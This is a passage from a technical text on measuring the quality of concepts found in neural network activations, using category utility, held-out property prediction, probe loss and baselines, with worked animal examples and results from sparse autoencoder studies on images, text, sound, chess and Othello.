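| Small / large | 1.063 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.016 |

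Without the division by K, putting each of the eight animals in its own category would score 0.969, and dividing them into birds and fish would score 0.781. Splitting a category can never lower the total gain, so single-item categories would always get the highest possible score. Dividing by K turns the total into the average contribution of a category, which, as Fisher says, makes it possible to compare divisions with different numbers of categories. Going from two categories to three then raises the score only if the total gain rises by more than 50 per cent. Separating the penguin from the other birds makes both attributes certain, but it raises the total gain by only 24 per cent, so the score falls.

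Dividing by the number of categories is a rough penalty on having many of them, and it doesn't follow from the guessing game. The penalty is severe, since clustering a network's activations into 1,000 groups instead of 500 requires twice the total gain to keep the same score. The divided score is therefore safer for choosing between groupings with similar numbers of categories than for deciding whether a network has 500 concepts or 1,000.

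### Entropy and continuous attributes

Information theory offers another way to measure how hard an attribute is to guess. The entropy of an attribute,

H(A) = −Σⱼ P(A = Vⱼ) log₂ P(A = Vⱼ)

is 0 bits when one value is certain and 1 bit when two values are equally likely. Replacing the guessing scores with entropies gives

CU = (1/K) Σₖ P(Cₖ) Σᵢ [ H(Aᵢ) − H(Aᵢ | Cₖ) ]

where H(Aᵢ | Cₖ) is the entropy of the attribute among members of category k. For the eight animals, feathers have an entropy of 1 bit and flight 0.954. Among birds, only flight is uncertain, with 0.811 bits, and among fish nothing is. Knowing whether an animal is a bird or a fish therefore removes 1.954 − 0.406 = 1.549 bits on average, and dividing by two gives 0.774. The division by size scores 0.024 and the single animals 0.244, so the order is the same as before. Gluck and Corter found few differences between the two forms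 in their own applications. The most significant were a few cases in which one form broke a tie that the other had left.

The entropy form also extends to attributes that are numbers, such as body length or one coordinate of an activation. According to Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025), in *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, a 1990 version of Cobweb handled such attributes by storing a mean and a standard deviation for each one and assuming a normal distribution. The entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is ½ ln(2πeσ²), now in natural units rather than bits. Subtracting one such entropy from another cancels the constants and leaves

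CU = (1/K) Σₖ P(Cₖ) Σᵢ ln(σᵢ / σᵢₖ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of attribute i over all items and σᵢₖ is its standard deviation within category k. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 overall and 1 inside each of two clusters, it contributes ln 2 = 0.693 before the division by K, and 0.347 after it.

The squared form also has a continuous version. The integral of a squared normal density is 1/(2√π σ), so each attribute contributes the difference between 1/σᵢₖ and 1/σᵢ, divided by 2√π. This contribution depends on the units. Measuring length in metres instead of centimetres multiplies it by 100, but doesn't change the logarithm of the ratio of the standard deviations. Both versions become infinite for a category with one member, because the standard deviation within that category is zero, so any program that uses them has to set a minimum σ.

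### When category utility equals mutual information

The mutual information between the category and the attributes measures how much knowing the category reduces uncertainty about all the attributes taken together. For a single attribute, it equals the entropy form of category utility without the division by K. With several attributes, the two can differ, because category utility calculates the reduction for each attribute separately and adds the results.

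The eight animals have only three combinations of the two attributes: feathers and flight (three animals), feathers without flight (one), and neither (four). The entropy of these combinations is 1.406 bits. After someone learns whether an animal is a bird or a fish, 0.406 bits remain on average, so the mutual information is exactly 1 bit, the most that a question with two equally likely answers can provide. The sum over attributes is 1.549 bits. It is 0.549 bits higher because it counts some information twice: anyone who knows that an animal has no feathers already knows that it doesn't fly. Adding the attribute "has a beak" would raise the sum by another full bit and leave the mutual information unchanged.

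The sum can also underestimate the mutual information. For the division by size, the sum is 0.049 bits and the mutual information is 0.156 bits. Feathers and flight always go together among the small animals but not among the large ones, so the category carries information about their combination that neither attribute shows alone.

An exact formula covers both cases. Let T be the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the combinations, which measures how much the attributes overlap over all items, and let T_C be the average of the same quantity within the categories. Then

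sum over attributes − mutual information = T − T_C

The two measures agree when T equals T_C. The simplest case is when the attributes are independent of one another both over all items and within every category, which makes both terms zero.

Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan (2026), in *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation*, assume that attributes are independent within categories, omit the factor 1/K, and write that category utility "is precisely the mutual information between features and concept". But the assumption only makes T_C zero, so the sum still exceeds the mutual information by T. The assumption holds for birds and fish, where feathers don't vary within either group, and the sum is more than half a bit too high. In practice the mistake may do little harm. T is the same however the data are divided, so if attributes are independent within the categories of every division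 being compared, both measures will rank the same division highest. Real divisions rarely all meet this condition, and the division by size does not.

Assuming a normal distribution adds another discrepancy, even with a single attribute. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 overall and 1 inside each of two equal clusters. The formula gives ln 10 = 2.30, but a division into two equal clusters can provide at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information. Two distant clusters don't form a normal distribution when pooled, so assuming they do overstates the initial uncertainty.

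### Activation coordinates and outside properties

The formula can be applied to a neural network with two quite different kinds of attributes. An internal score uses the coordinates of the activations, and an external score uses properties of the inputs, such as part of speech.

Barari and colleagues describe Cobweb/4V, a version of Cobweb for images that uses a close relative of the internal score. Each category stores the mean and standard deviation of every pixel, and the program uses the entropy form to decide how to arrange the categories. The same calculation would work on the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation, where it would reward clusters whose members have similar values on many coordinates. But k-means is already designed to find tight clusters, so a high internal score after k-means mostly confirms that it found them. Like reconstruction error, the score gives no evidence about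 what a cluster means.

Correlated coordinates also inflate the internal score, for the same reason that a beak inflates the score for birds. The formula treats coordinates one at a time, so rotating the axes of activation space can change the score for the same clusters, even though every distance between activations stays the same.

To compute an external score, a tester might run the eight animal names through a language model, cluster the activations, and look up feathers and flight in a reference book. If the activations formed two tight clusters by size, the internal score would be high but the external score would be only 0.016. The external score is the one that tests whether a concept supports predictions about the world, but the tester has to keep the attributes used to form the clusters separate from those used to score them. Cobweb/4V, for example, stores the class label of each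 training image alongside its pixels. If the label helps form the categories, their ability to predict it is no longer independent evidence for them.

### Scoring one latent

Fisher's formula requires each item to belong to exactly one category, but several latents of a sparse autoencoder can be active on the same input. A tester can instead score one latent at a time, treating the inputs where it is active as one category and the rest as the other.

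Gluck and Corter give two versions of the measure for a single category. In one, the guesser learns whether or not the item belongs to it. In the other, the guesser learns something only when the item does belong, and otherwise falls back on the base rates. Corter and Gluck later wrote this one-sided version as

CU(c) = P(c) Σ_f [ P(f | c)² − P(f)² ]

where the sum covers features that an item either has or lacks, and only the presence of a feature counts. In their tabloid example, where tabloids make up a third of all newspapers, pictures on the cover contribute 0.33 × (0.9² − 0.6²) = 0.15 and black ink contributes nothing.

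The one-sided version works badly for rare properties if it also counts their absence. Suppose a latent is active on 10 per cent of tokens, and 40 per cent of those are past-tense verbs, compared with 10 per cent of all tokens. The association is strong, but the expected guessing score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 when the latent is active and 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 for tokens in general, so the latent gets a negative score. This happens because "no" is a safe guess for tokens in general but an uncertain one when the latent is active.

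The two-sided version avoids this by including what the guesser learns when the latent is inactive. For a property with two values, the gain simplifies to

gain = 2q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)²

where q is the share of inputs on which the latent is active, p₁ is the rate of the property among those inputs, and p₀ is its rate among the rest. This can't be negative. In the example, p₀ is 0.067 and the gain is 0.02. There are always two groups, so dividing by K would halve every latent's score without changing their order.

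A latent that is active on robin, sparrow, eagle and trout would be an imperfect detector of birds. Three of those four animals have feathers, compared with one of the other four, which gives a gain of 2 × 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.125. Three of the four fly, compared with none of the others, which gives a gain of 0.281. The total of 0.406 is about half of the 0.781 that a perfect bird latent would get.

Gluck and Corter tested both versions against reaction times from three artificial sets of categories, in which the level people recognised fastest was the top, the middle or the bottom. The two-sided version put the levels in the right order in all three sets, while the one-sided version produced one tie. This is weak evidence because there were only three sets. The negative scores are the better reason to prefer the two-sided version.

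Even the two-sided version gives rare properties little weight. The largest possible gain for a property with base rate p is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 if half the inputs have the property and about 0.02 if one in a hundred do. A latent that perfectly detected a rare grammatical form could therefore score below one that was only loosely correlated with nouns. A tester who wants every property to count equally can divide each gain by its maximum, which gives the squared correlation between the latent and the property.

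### Limits of the measure

The formula scores a division on the same items used to estimate the property rates, so even a random division gets some credit on average. Randomly dividing n items into K categories gives an expected total gain of (K − 1)/(n − 1) times the maximum. For eight animals in two groups, that is one-seventh of 0.969, which gives a category utility of 0.069 after dividing by the number of groups. The division by size scores 0.016, which is below the random average. For 300 animal names in 100 clusters, a random division would be expected to get about a third of the maximum gain. A high score on the original items therefore doesn't replace a test on held-out animals or on a held-out property such as "swims".

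Category utility also ignores any order among an attribute's values. If size had four values from tiny to enormous, a category split evenly between tiny and small animals would score the same as one split evenly between tiny and enormous ones. The version for continuous attributes avoids this problem, but it requires real measurements.

The base rates depend on which items the tester includes. Corter and Gluck scored nine familiar categories, such as apples, guitars and chairs, against the broader and narrower categories around them, using lists of features that people had supplied. The familiar category scored highest in all nine cases. But the fruit were compared only with other fruit, so "fruit" automatically scored zero. When Corter and Gluck added an invented contrasting category to each set, the familiar category scored highest in only five cases. The invented category shared no features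 with the original, which probably favoured the broad categories too much. Similarly, a network's latent for legal language may score well on general web text but close to zero on a collection of court rulings, where nearly every token is legal.

The list of attributes matters at least as much. Suppose the table also recorded the animals' length and weight, each as small or large, and both matched the size column. The division by size would then score 0.516, while the division into birds and fish would stay at 0.391. Corter and Gluck note that weights could make some features count more than others, but someone still has to choose the weights. If a tester's list has thirty grammatical properties and two about meaning, the highest-scoring latents will mostly be grammatical ones.

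## Testing concepts on held-out properties, step by step

Predicting held-out properties is a stricter test of concepts than category utility on the original items. The evaluator hides some properties until the concepts are final, then uses the concepts to predict those properties for inputs that were not used to find them.

### The procedure

1. List the properties and set some aside for scoring. Nobody may use these to choose the layer, the settings of the discovery method or the concepts to keep.
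2. Split the inputs into a discovery part and a test part, with all the tokens of a document in the same part.
3. Run the discovery method on the activations of the discovery part.
4. Freeze the cluster centres, autoencoder weights and cut-offs, along with any centring and scaling of the activations.
5. Look up the held-out properties of the discovery inputs and work out how common each one is within each concept.
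6. Run the test inputs through the network, find the frozen concept that each one falls under, and predict its properties from those rates.
7. Look up the answers, and compare the predictions with those of someone who knows only the base rates.

Some properties, such as the topic of a news story, apply to a whole text, but each activation belongs to a single token. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses the activation at the last token, because by then the network has processed the whole text.

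The rates need a correction for small concepts. If a concept has three members and all of them swim, its raw rate is 100 per cent, and in bits the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite. A common remedy is to add one imaginary member with the property and one without,

r = (m + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of members and m is the number that have the property. Three out of three then gives 80 per cent.

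To measure accuracy, the guesser always names the more likely answer. The gain is the share of test inputs guessed correctly with the concept minus the share guessed correctly from the base rate. The gain in bits is

gain = (1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ P(yᵢ | cᵢ) / P(yᵢ) ]

where N is the number of test inputs, yᵢ is the true answer for input i, P(yᵢ | cᵢ) is the probability that the concept's rate gave to that answer, and P(yᵢ) is the probability from the base rate. On new inputs the gain can be negative. For a single latent, the inputs where it is active and those where it is inactive each have their own rate.

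*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* instead reports the chance that a probe ranks an input with the property above one without it. This measure doesn't require a cut-off, but it doesn't show how much the prediction improves on the base rate.

### Holding out "swims"

Of the eight animals, the four fish and the penguin swim, and the robin, sparrow and eagle don't. Someone who knows nothing about one of these animals should guess that it swims, and will be right five times in eight.

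| Division | Swimmers in each group | Correct guesses | Uncertainty left | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.954 | – |
| Birds / fish | 1 of 4, 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 | 0.406 | 0.549 |
| Small / large | 2 of 4, 3 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 0.906 | 0.049 |

Someone who knows an animal is a bird guesses that it doesn't swim, and is wrong only about the penguin. Knowing the animal's size doesn't improve accuracy and removes very little uncertainty.

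This example holds out the property but not the instances, since the rates and the guesses concern the same eight animals. This makes it easy for a division to score well by chance. Of the 35 ways to divide eight animals into two groups of four, five gain 0.549 bits on swimming and the other 30 gain 0.049. The division by size therefore gets the lowest score possible for two equal groups, and a random equal division has a one in seven chance of scoring as well as the division into birds and fish.

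"Swims" is also a weak held-out property, because every animal in this table either flies or swims and none does both, so the swimming column is the flying column reversed. Adding a duck, which does both, would break this pattern. If someone chose the division into birds and fish because it scored well on feathers and flight, that choice guaranteed part of its success on swimming. Flight alone predicts swimming correctly for all eight animals, which is better than the concept does. The test would be fairer if the division came from activations, but the tester would still need to compare the concept with flight.

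### Why single-animal categories fail on new animals

With each animal in its own category, all eight guesses about swimming are right and the gain is 0.954 bits, the highest possible. To test new animals, suppose the discovery part contains the robin, sparrow, penguin, trout, salmon and shark, and the test part contains the eagle and the eel. With the correction for small numbers, the swimming rate is 5/8 overall, 2/5 for birds and 4/5 for fish. Guessing from the overall base rate gives "swims" for both test animals, which is wrong for the eagle. Guessing from the separate rates for birds and fish gives the right answer for both and gains 0.517 bits per animal.

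Strictly, a category that contains only a penguin or only a robin doesn't apply to an eagle, so the guesser has to use the base rate and the gain is zero. The tester could instead assign each new animal to the category of the nearest known one. Suppose the eagle's activation is nearest to the penguin's, perhaps because both are large birds, and the eel's is nearest to the shark's. Each of those categories has a corrected swimming rate of 2/3. The guess is wrong for the eagle and right for the eel, so accuracy is no better than with the base rate, and the gain is −0.038 bits. If the eagle were nearest to the robin, both guesses would be right and the gain would be 0.462 bits. That is still less than the gain from the bird and fish categories, because one example justifies only a cautious prediction.

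Copying the properties of the nearest known animal can work well when the data are clean, but that success comes from the distances in activation space, not the categories. *Noise-Tolerant Conceptual Clustering* (Fisher, 1989) examines this strategy in Cobweb, which builds a tree of categories that ends in single stored cases. Predicting from the best-matching stored case worked best when Cobweb had seen few cases and the data contained no errors. As cases and errors increased, these predictions increasingly reproduced the errors, and larger categories higher in the tree predicted better.

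### Scoring concepts and scoring properties

The procedure gives a gain for every pair of a concept and a property. A tester can count how many properties a given concept predicts, which could be called its breadth, or how many properties on the list have at least one concept that predicts them, which could be called coverage. Mill's argument about Kinds concerns breadth, while most tests of sparse autoencoders measure coverage.

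The usual measure of coverage is probe loss, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, the method fits a logistic regression to every latent separately and keeps the lowest error:

probe loss = minᵢ,w,b −E[ y log σ(wzᵢ + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b)) ]

Here y is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if not, and zᵢ is the value of latent i before the autoencoder sets any values to zero. The regression has constants w and b, and σ turns wzᵢ + b into a probability by the logistic formula given earlier.

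A concept set can do well on one of these scores and badly on the other. For example, a dataset might record six properties of animals. Feathers, a beak and wings always occur together, while being large, being nocturnal and being striped are independent of them and of one another.

| Concept set | Properties predicted per concept | Properties with a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Four latents that all detect birds | 3 | 3 of 6 |
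| One latent each for birds, large, nocturnal and striped | 1.5 | 6 of 6 |
| The previous four latents plus 996 that track nothing | 0.006 | 6 of 6 |

The four bird latents have the greatest breadth but miss half the properties. Adding 996 useless latents to a good set leaves its coverage perfect, because coverage uses only the best latent for each property. A larger dictionary therefore has an advantage on probe loss even if most of its latents are useless.

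Only breadth allows a property to be fully held out. To find the best latent for "verb", for example, the tester has to look at which tokens are verbs, so that property is no longer held out. One compromise is to choose a latent by one property and score it on the others.

Coverage can also miss information that is spread over several latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) therefore trains probes on the best one, two and five latents for each property, and another on all the latents. If a property can be predicted well from five latents but not from one, this suggests that the dictionary represents the property without having a single concept for it.

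Raw probe losses aren't comparable between properties. Always predicting the base rate gives a loss of 0.693 for a property that half the inputs have, but only 0.056 for one that 1% of inputs have. A probe loss of 0.05 is therefore excellent for the first property and barely better than the base rate for the second. Cornet and colleagues report the median raw loss across the classes of a dataset, which is enough to compare methods on that dataset but doesn't show how much any of them improves on the base rate. Subtracting the probe's loss from the base-rate loss and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the improvement in bits.

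### Baselines and ceilings

A gain over the base rate shows that a concept carries some information. To find out whether the gain is due to the discovery method, the tester has to know how well simpler concepts would predict the same property.

The simplest baseline shuffles the inputs among the clusters at random, keeping each cluster the same size. On the discovery inputs, these random clusters show some gain by luck, as with the 35 divisions of the animals. On new inputs they should show none, so a clearly positive result points to a mistake in the procedure. A tougher baseline picks random activations as cluster centres and assigns every input to the nearest one. These clusters reflect how the activations are distributed, but involve no search for good centres. If they predict properties as well as k-means clusters do, the predictive success comes from the network's activations rather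 than from the search.

For sparse autoencoders, a similar baseline uses random weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes two versions of this baseline. One has its threshold adjusted so that about 25 latents are active, as in the trained autoencoder. Without that adjustment, a difference in score might only reflect how often the latents are active. Another control in the paper keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the decoder directions among the latents. A probe uses only the encoder's values, so the shuffling can't change its score. Property prediction therefore doesn't test whether a latent's decoder direction is right.

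Single neurons and principal components are stronger baselines. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compares its latents with the individual coordinates of the activation. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. If a few of them predict the properties as well as the latents do, the sparse dictionary has no advantage on this test.

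Methods should be compared on the same number of candidate concepts, because when the score is based on the best concept, a larger set has more chances to succeed. Cornet and colleagues compare 6,144 of their concepts with 768 from independent component analysis, which cannot produce more concepts than the activation has dimensions. They acknowledge that very large concept sets could bias the evaluation. A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw 768 of the 6,144 concepts at random and average the results.

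A supervised probe, trained on the whole activation with the property's labels, gives an estimate of the best possible score. If even this probe fails, the concepts probably fail because the layer lacks the information or holds it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures the gap between probes and autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Its score, F1, is high only if a detector finds most occurrences of a feature and gives few false alarms. Probes on the whole activation averaged 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best type of autoencoder.

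Such a ceiling is only as good as the supervised method. Cornet and colleagues use linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that the groups have normal distributions of the same shape. On one text model, this method recognised names of people and places much less well than their unsupervised concepts did (a loss of 0.633 against 0.215). With artificial activations, the tester can avoid this problem by building a perfect autoencoder from the true features, as Chanin does. If the perfect autoencoder doesn't get close to the top score, the score is flawed.

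### Random labels, description length and lucky latents

If 6,144 concepts are all useless, each predicting a property no better than a coin toss, the best-scoring one will still be right by luck about 68 per cent of the time on 100 inputs, half of which have the property. On 10,000 inputs, the best will be right about 52 per cent of the time. More data helps, but it is cleaner to choose the best concept on one set of inputs and score it on another. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* picks the latents whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the property, trains the probe on those latents, and then scores it on held-out examples. The same separation is needed for settings such as cut-offs, and *SynthSAEBench* chooses each feature's cut-off on 200,000 activations from the training part. Cornet and colleagues list a training and a test part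 for each dataset, but they define the score only as the lowest loss over all concepts, so it is unclear whether they chose and scored each concept on the same inputs.

To check the whole procedure, the tester can shuffle a property's labels among the inputs and repeat every step, including the choice of the best latent. Shuffling keeps the base rate the same but breaks the link between the inputs and their labels. If the chosen latent still shows a clear gain, the tester has probably chosen and scored it on the same inputs.

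With text, it is more revealing to give each word one random label and use it every time the word occurs. A cluster that contains only a few words will predict these meaningless labels on new text, because the same words occur again. If a set of clusters gains 0.30 bits on "verb" and 0.25 bits on random word labels with the same base rate, most of its success on "verb" may come from recognising words it has seen before. Keeping some words out of the discovery part altogether would test this directly.

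Description length can penalise categories that are too small to learn from. Here it is the number of bits needed to send the swimming column, one animal at a time, to a receiver who already knows the categories. The receiver predicts each answer from the corrected swimming rate among earlier members of the same category. An answer with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

With eight single-animal categories, no category has an earlier member to predict from, so every prediction is 50–50 and the column takes 8 bits to send. With birds and fish as the categories, it takes 6.64 bits. With small and large animals, it takes 9.23 bits, more than the 8.98 bits needed with no categories at all. Dividing the animals by size removes a little uncertainty, but learning two rates instead of one adds more bits than this saves. The total can also include the bits needed to identify the chosen latent.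 For one latent out of 16,384, that is 14 bits, which is trivial if the latent improves predictions for a million tokens but not for a hundred.

Finally, the score has some noise. Chanin repeats each evaluation of the same autoencoder with five random seeds. If the results have a standard deviation of s, two autoencoders evaluated once each have to differ by about 3.9s before the difference is reliable. For one version of single-latent probing, the required difference was 0.035 in accuracy. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, check other measures of concepts in a similar way. They compute a measure twice for every concept and correlate the results, and the usual minimum correlation is 0.9.

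### Where properties come from and how they leak

The most direct way to get properties is to have people annotate the inputs. The 874 attributes that Cornet and colleagues test include parts of speech, types of name, the artists and styles of paintings, and the sounds in audio clips. Databases and reference books provide facts about the things that inputs refer to, such as whether an animal lays eggs. With these sources, a tester can check hundreds of properties of the same animals with little extra work, but only if they can link each input to the right entry.

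Metadata labels come with the data and were created for other purposes. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* uses 35 tasks from five collections, with labels such as the profession of the person in a biography, the category of a reviewed product and the programming language of a piece of code. These labels are plentiful, but they mostly describe whole documents.

A tester can also use something the network does later, such as which word it outputs next, as the held-out property. This needs no human labels and shows whether a concept is informative about the network's behaviour. It is a weaker test of whether the concept is informative about the world, since the network can be wrong. The test also gets easier to pass for concepts from layers near the output, because the last layer's activation determines the next word almost directly.

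Held-out properties can leak into discovery through the choice of settings. Cornet and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths for each of three older types of autoencoder and kept the one with the lowest probe loss, so the test properties helped to choose the autoencoders. This leak favours the autoencoders, so it doesn't undermine the finding that clustering differences did better. But their scores are probably somewhat better than they would be on new properties.

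The network's own training can be another source of leakage. Cornet and colleagues tested an audio network on the 527 sound classes of AudioSet, a collection of labelled clips, after other researchers had already trained it to recognise those classes. This leakage is more direct than a language model having read that sparrows lay eggs, because training rewarded the network for producing the same labels used in the test. A good score shows that the method can recover categories the network was trained to recognise, but it is weaker evidence that the method would find useful categories the network hadn't been taught.

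Related inputs can leak too. WikiArt, a collection of paintings, has no standard split, so Cornet and colleagues put the even-numbered pictures in the training part and the odd-numbered ones in the test part. If similar works by the same painter sit next to each other in the collection, this split will tend to divide them between the two parts. Holding out whole artists would make a stricter test for a property such as "landscape", but it is impossible for one such as "painted by Monet".

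### Fisher's flexible prediction

Judging categories by how well they predict hidden attributes goes back to the first work on Cobweb. Fisher (1987), in *Conceptual Clustering, Learning from Examples, and Inference*, used 47 cases of soybean disease, each described by 35 attributes and a diagnosis. Cobweb added the cases to its tree one at a time. After every fifth case, Fisher removed the diagnosis from the cases not yet added to the tree, had Cobweb find the best-matching stored case for each, and used that case's diagnosis as the prediction. After five cases, 88 per cent of the predictions for the other 42 were right, and after ten, all the predictions for the remaining cases were right. Always guessing the most common disease was right 36 per cent of the time.

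Fisher repeated the test for each of the other attributes. Across all 36, Cobweb averaged 88 per cent accuracy, and guessing the most common value averaged 72. (Fisher's longer article of the same year gives 87 and 74.) The gain was much larger for attributes that depended strongly on the others, with a correlation of 0.88 between dependence and gain. For four attributes that were nearly independent of the rest, Cobweb did worse than guessing. An average over properties therefore depends heavily on how many are predictable, so a tester should report the gain for each property separately.

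Fisher trained a separate decision tree for each attribute, with a program called ID3, to serve as an upper bound. The single Cobweb tree did about as well as the 36 decision trees, or slightly better. Fisher was cautious about this result because the data set was small and his version of ID3 had no protection against exceptional cases.

In the 1989 paper, Fisher calls the task "flexible prediction", meaning the prediction of any attribute rather than a single class, and hides each attribute of every test case in turn. In the later *Iterative Optimization and Simplification of Hierarchical Clusterings*, Fisher treats the error rate on such tasks as an external way to judge a clustering. *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (Singaravadivelan and Langley, 2026) lists prediction of all missing attributes among Cobweb's basic abilities. *Incremental and Data-Efficient Concept Formation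 to Support Masked Word Prediction* (Lian, Baglodi and MacLellan, 2024) applies this kind of prediction to language by hiding a word in a sentence and predicting it from its neighbours. The program combines predictions from many concepts, and its accuracy rose with the number of concepts until it levelled off at around 4,000.

In flexible prediction, unlike the procedure for held-out properties, the categories are formed using the property they later predict. Fisher hid the diagnosis in the test cases, but the training cases included it and Cobweb treated it like any other attribute. In a separate run, Fisher left the diagnosis out entirely, and Cobweb still formed four categories that matched the four diseases. However, Fisher checked this match on the same 47 cases that had formed the categories, not on new ones.

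No published benchmark seems to combine concepts found in activations, category utility and fully held-out properties, although each part has a precedent. Cobweb experiments use category utility and predict missing attributes of new instances, but they mostly build the categories from those same attributes. Probing tests for sparse autoencoders use concepts found in activations without labels and score them on new inputs, but they use each property to choose the latent that is tested on it, so they measure how well the latents cover the properties. The new step would be to fix the concepts without using the held-out properties, and then use category utility on new inputs to measure how many of those properties each concept predicts.

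## What property-prediction tests have found

Most published tests measure coverage, so they use the same properties to help choose the concepts and to score them. The more careful tests score the chosen concepts on new instances.

### Probe loss on images, text and sound

Cornet and colleagues ran an unusually wide comparison of eight unsupervised methods, six of them types of sparse autoencoder. They used 20 tasks, each pairing one network with one set of labels. The comparison used 874 attributes from five datasets: ImageNet photographs of 100 kinds of object, WikiArt paintings, film reviews, news text with a label for every token, and sound clips.

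Clustered differences had the lowest median loss on 13 of the 20 tasks. Their average rank was 1.65, compared with 2.65 for TopK autoencoders and 3.20 for archetypal autoencoders, which build each direction from real activations. Archetypal autoencoders had the lowest median loss on four of the other seven tasks.

| Task and network | Clustered differences | TopK | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, DINOv2 | 0.0055 | 0.0096 | 0.0044 |
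| Objects, CLIP | 0.0128 | 0.0154 | 0.0083 |
| Painters, CLIP | 0.0119 | 0.0125 | 0.0084 |
| Types of name, DeBERTa | 0.0665 | 0.0839 | 0.0429 |
| Film reviews, DeBERTa | 0.6849 | 0.6858 | 0.6394 |
| Sounds, AST | 0.0164 | 0.0169 | 0.0164 |

If the 100 kinds of object are equally common, the base-rate loss is 0.056. On DINOv2, an image network, clustering removes 90 per cent of that loss, TopK 83 per cent and the supervised method 92 per cent. For film reviews, half of them positive, clustering removes about 1 per cent of the base-rate loss and the supervised method only 8 per cent, so clustering's small advantage over TopK there is not worth interpreting.

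Cornet and colleagues may have chosen the best concept and scored it on the same inputs, which would make its loss look too low. By a rough calculation, if all 6,144 concepts were useless and independent of one another, luck would lower the best loss by about 0.0015 on the 5,000 test photographs, or by a tenth of that on the 50,000 training photographs. This probably wouldn't change the order of clustering and TopK on DINOv2, because their losses differ by 0.0041 and both had the same number of concepts to choose from. Smaller differences are less reliable. For the styles of paintings on CLIP, TopK's loss was 0.0558 and clustering's was 0.0560, a difference about as large as luck could produce. The supervised method fits hundreds of weights for each property, so scoring it on its own training data would help it most and exaggerate its lead over clustering.

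On the 527 sound classes, clustering beat each rival on at least 366. Cornet and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶ for this result, but their test treats the classes as independent. Each clip can have several labels, and labels that often occur together aren't separate evidence. They also set TopK's learning rate by its reconstruction error on one network and one dataset, then used that rate everywhere, which is another reason for caution.

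The advantage came from combining differences with weighted clustering. K-means on the activations themselves, with the same weighting, gave a loss of 0.0133 on the task of recognising painters with CLIP, compared with 0.0119 for differences. On types of name, the losses were 0.1184 for activations and 0.0665 for differences. A TopK autoencoder did worse when trained on differences than when trained on activations. The number of concepts doesn't explain the advantage, because 2,000 clustered differences beat every rival method with 6,144 concepts on the painter task.

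*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested concepts that sparse autoencoders found in DINOv3, an image network, against the labelled objects in ADE20K, a collection of scene images. The study chose each autoencoder by its probe loss on the training images, then reported scores on separate validation images, with each loss given relative to the base-rate loss. Even the original type of sparse autoencoder recovered the object classes better than older unsupervised methods with similar reconstruction error. Principal components, for instance, included no recognisable concept for "toilet".

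A weak baseline can make such results look better than they are. In *SPARC* (2025), which trains autoencoders across several networks at once, every version had an average probe loss below 0.69 on 432 image properties. But for rare properties, predicting the base rate also gives a loss well below 0.69. The paper uses the losses mainly to rank its own variants.

### Recovering the state of a board game

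Tests on photographs and text depend on whatever labels people have supplied, but a program can work out every fact about a position in a board game. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this in an early test of sparse autoencoders. The test used two small networks, one trained to predict moves in 16 million human chess games and the other in 20 million randomly generated Othello games. Both networks received only lists of moves.

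The main properties are whether a particular piece is on a particular square, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting colours separately, and 64 squares, which makes 768 properties. Othello has two colours of disc and the same number of squares, which makes 128. Chess also has a list of strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

Coverage here has an exact definition. For each latent, the tester sets a cut-off at some fraction of the latent's highest value and treats any position above it as a prediction that the property is present. Precision is the share of these predictions that are right, recall is the share of the property's occurrences that the latent finds, and

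F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is then the average over all properties of the best F1 that any latent reaches:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ,ₜ F1(i, t, g)

where G is the set of properties, i a latent and t one of ten cut-offs from 0 to 0.9 of the maximum.

The second measure, board reconstruction, combines predictions from multiple latents. On 1,000 training games, the tester lists the properties that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, the tester predicts a property whenever any latent listed for it is active, then compares the predicted board with the real one, again using F1.

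A dictionary can score badly on coverage and well on reconstruction. Suppose five latents each detect a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3 and never give a false alarm. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so the best F1, and the contribution to coverage, is 0.33. Together they find every such knight, which gives a perfect F1 of 1. Karvonen and colleagues found a gap of this kind in both games:

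| Source of the predictions | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Supervised probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The supervised probes show that the activations contain almost the whole board. The autoencoders recover most of it, but they seldom represent a particular piece on a particular square with its own latent. Autoencoders recover little of the board from an untrained network with random weights, so the latents depend on something the trained network learnt about the game. Coverage is higher for the untrained Othello network than for the untrained chess network, probably because a high F1 is easier to reach on common properties. Up to 64 of the 128 Othello properties can be true at once,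 compared with at most 32 of the 768 in chess.

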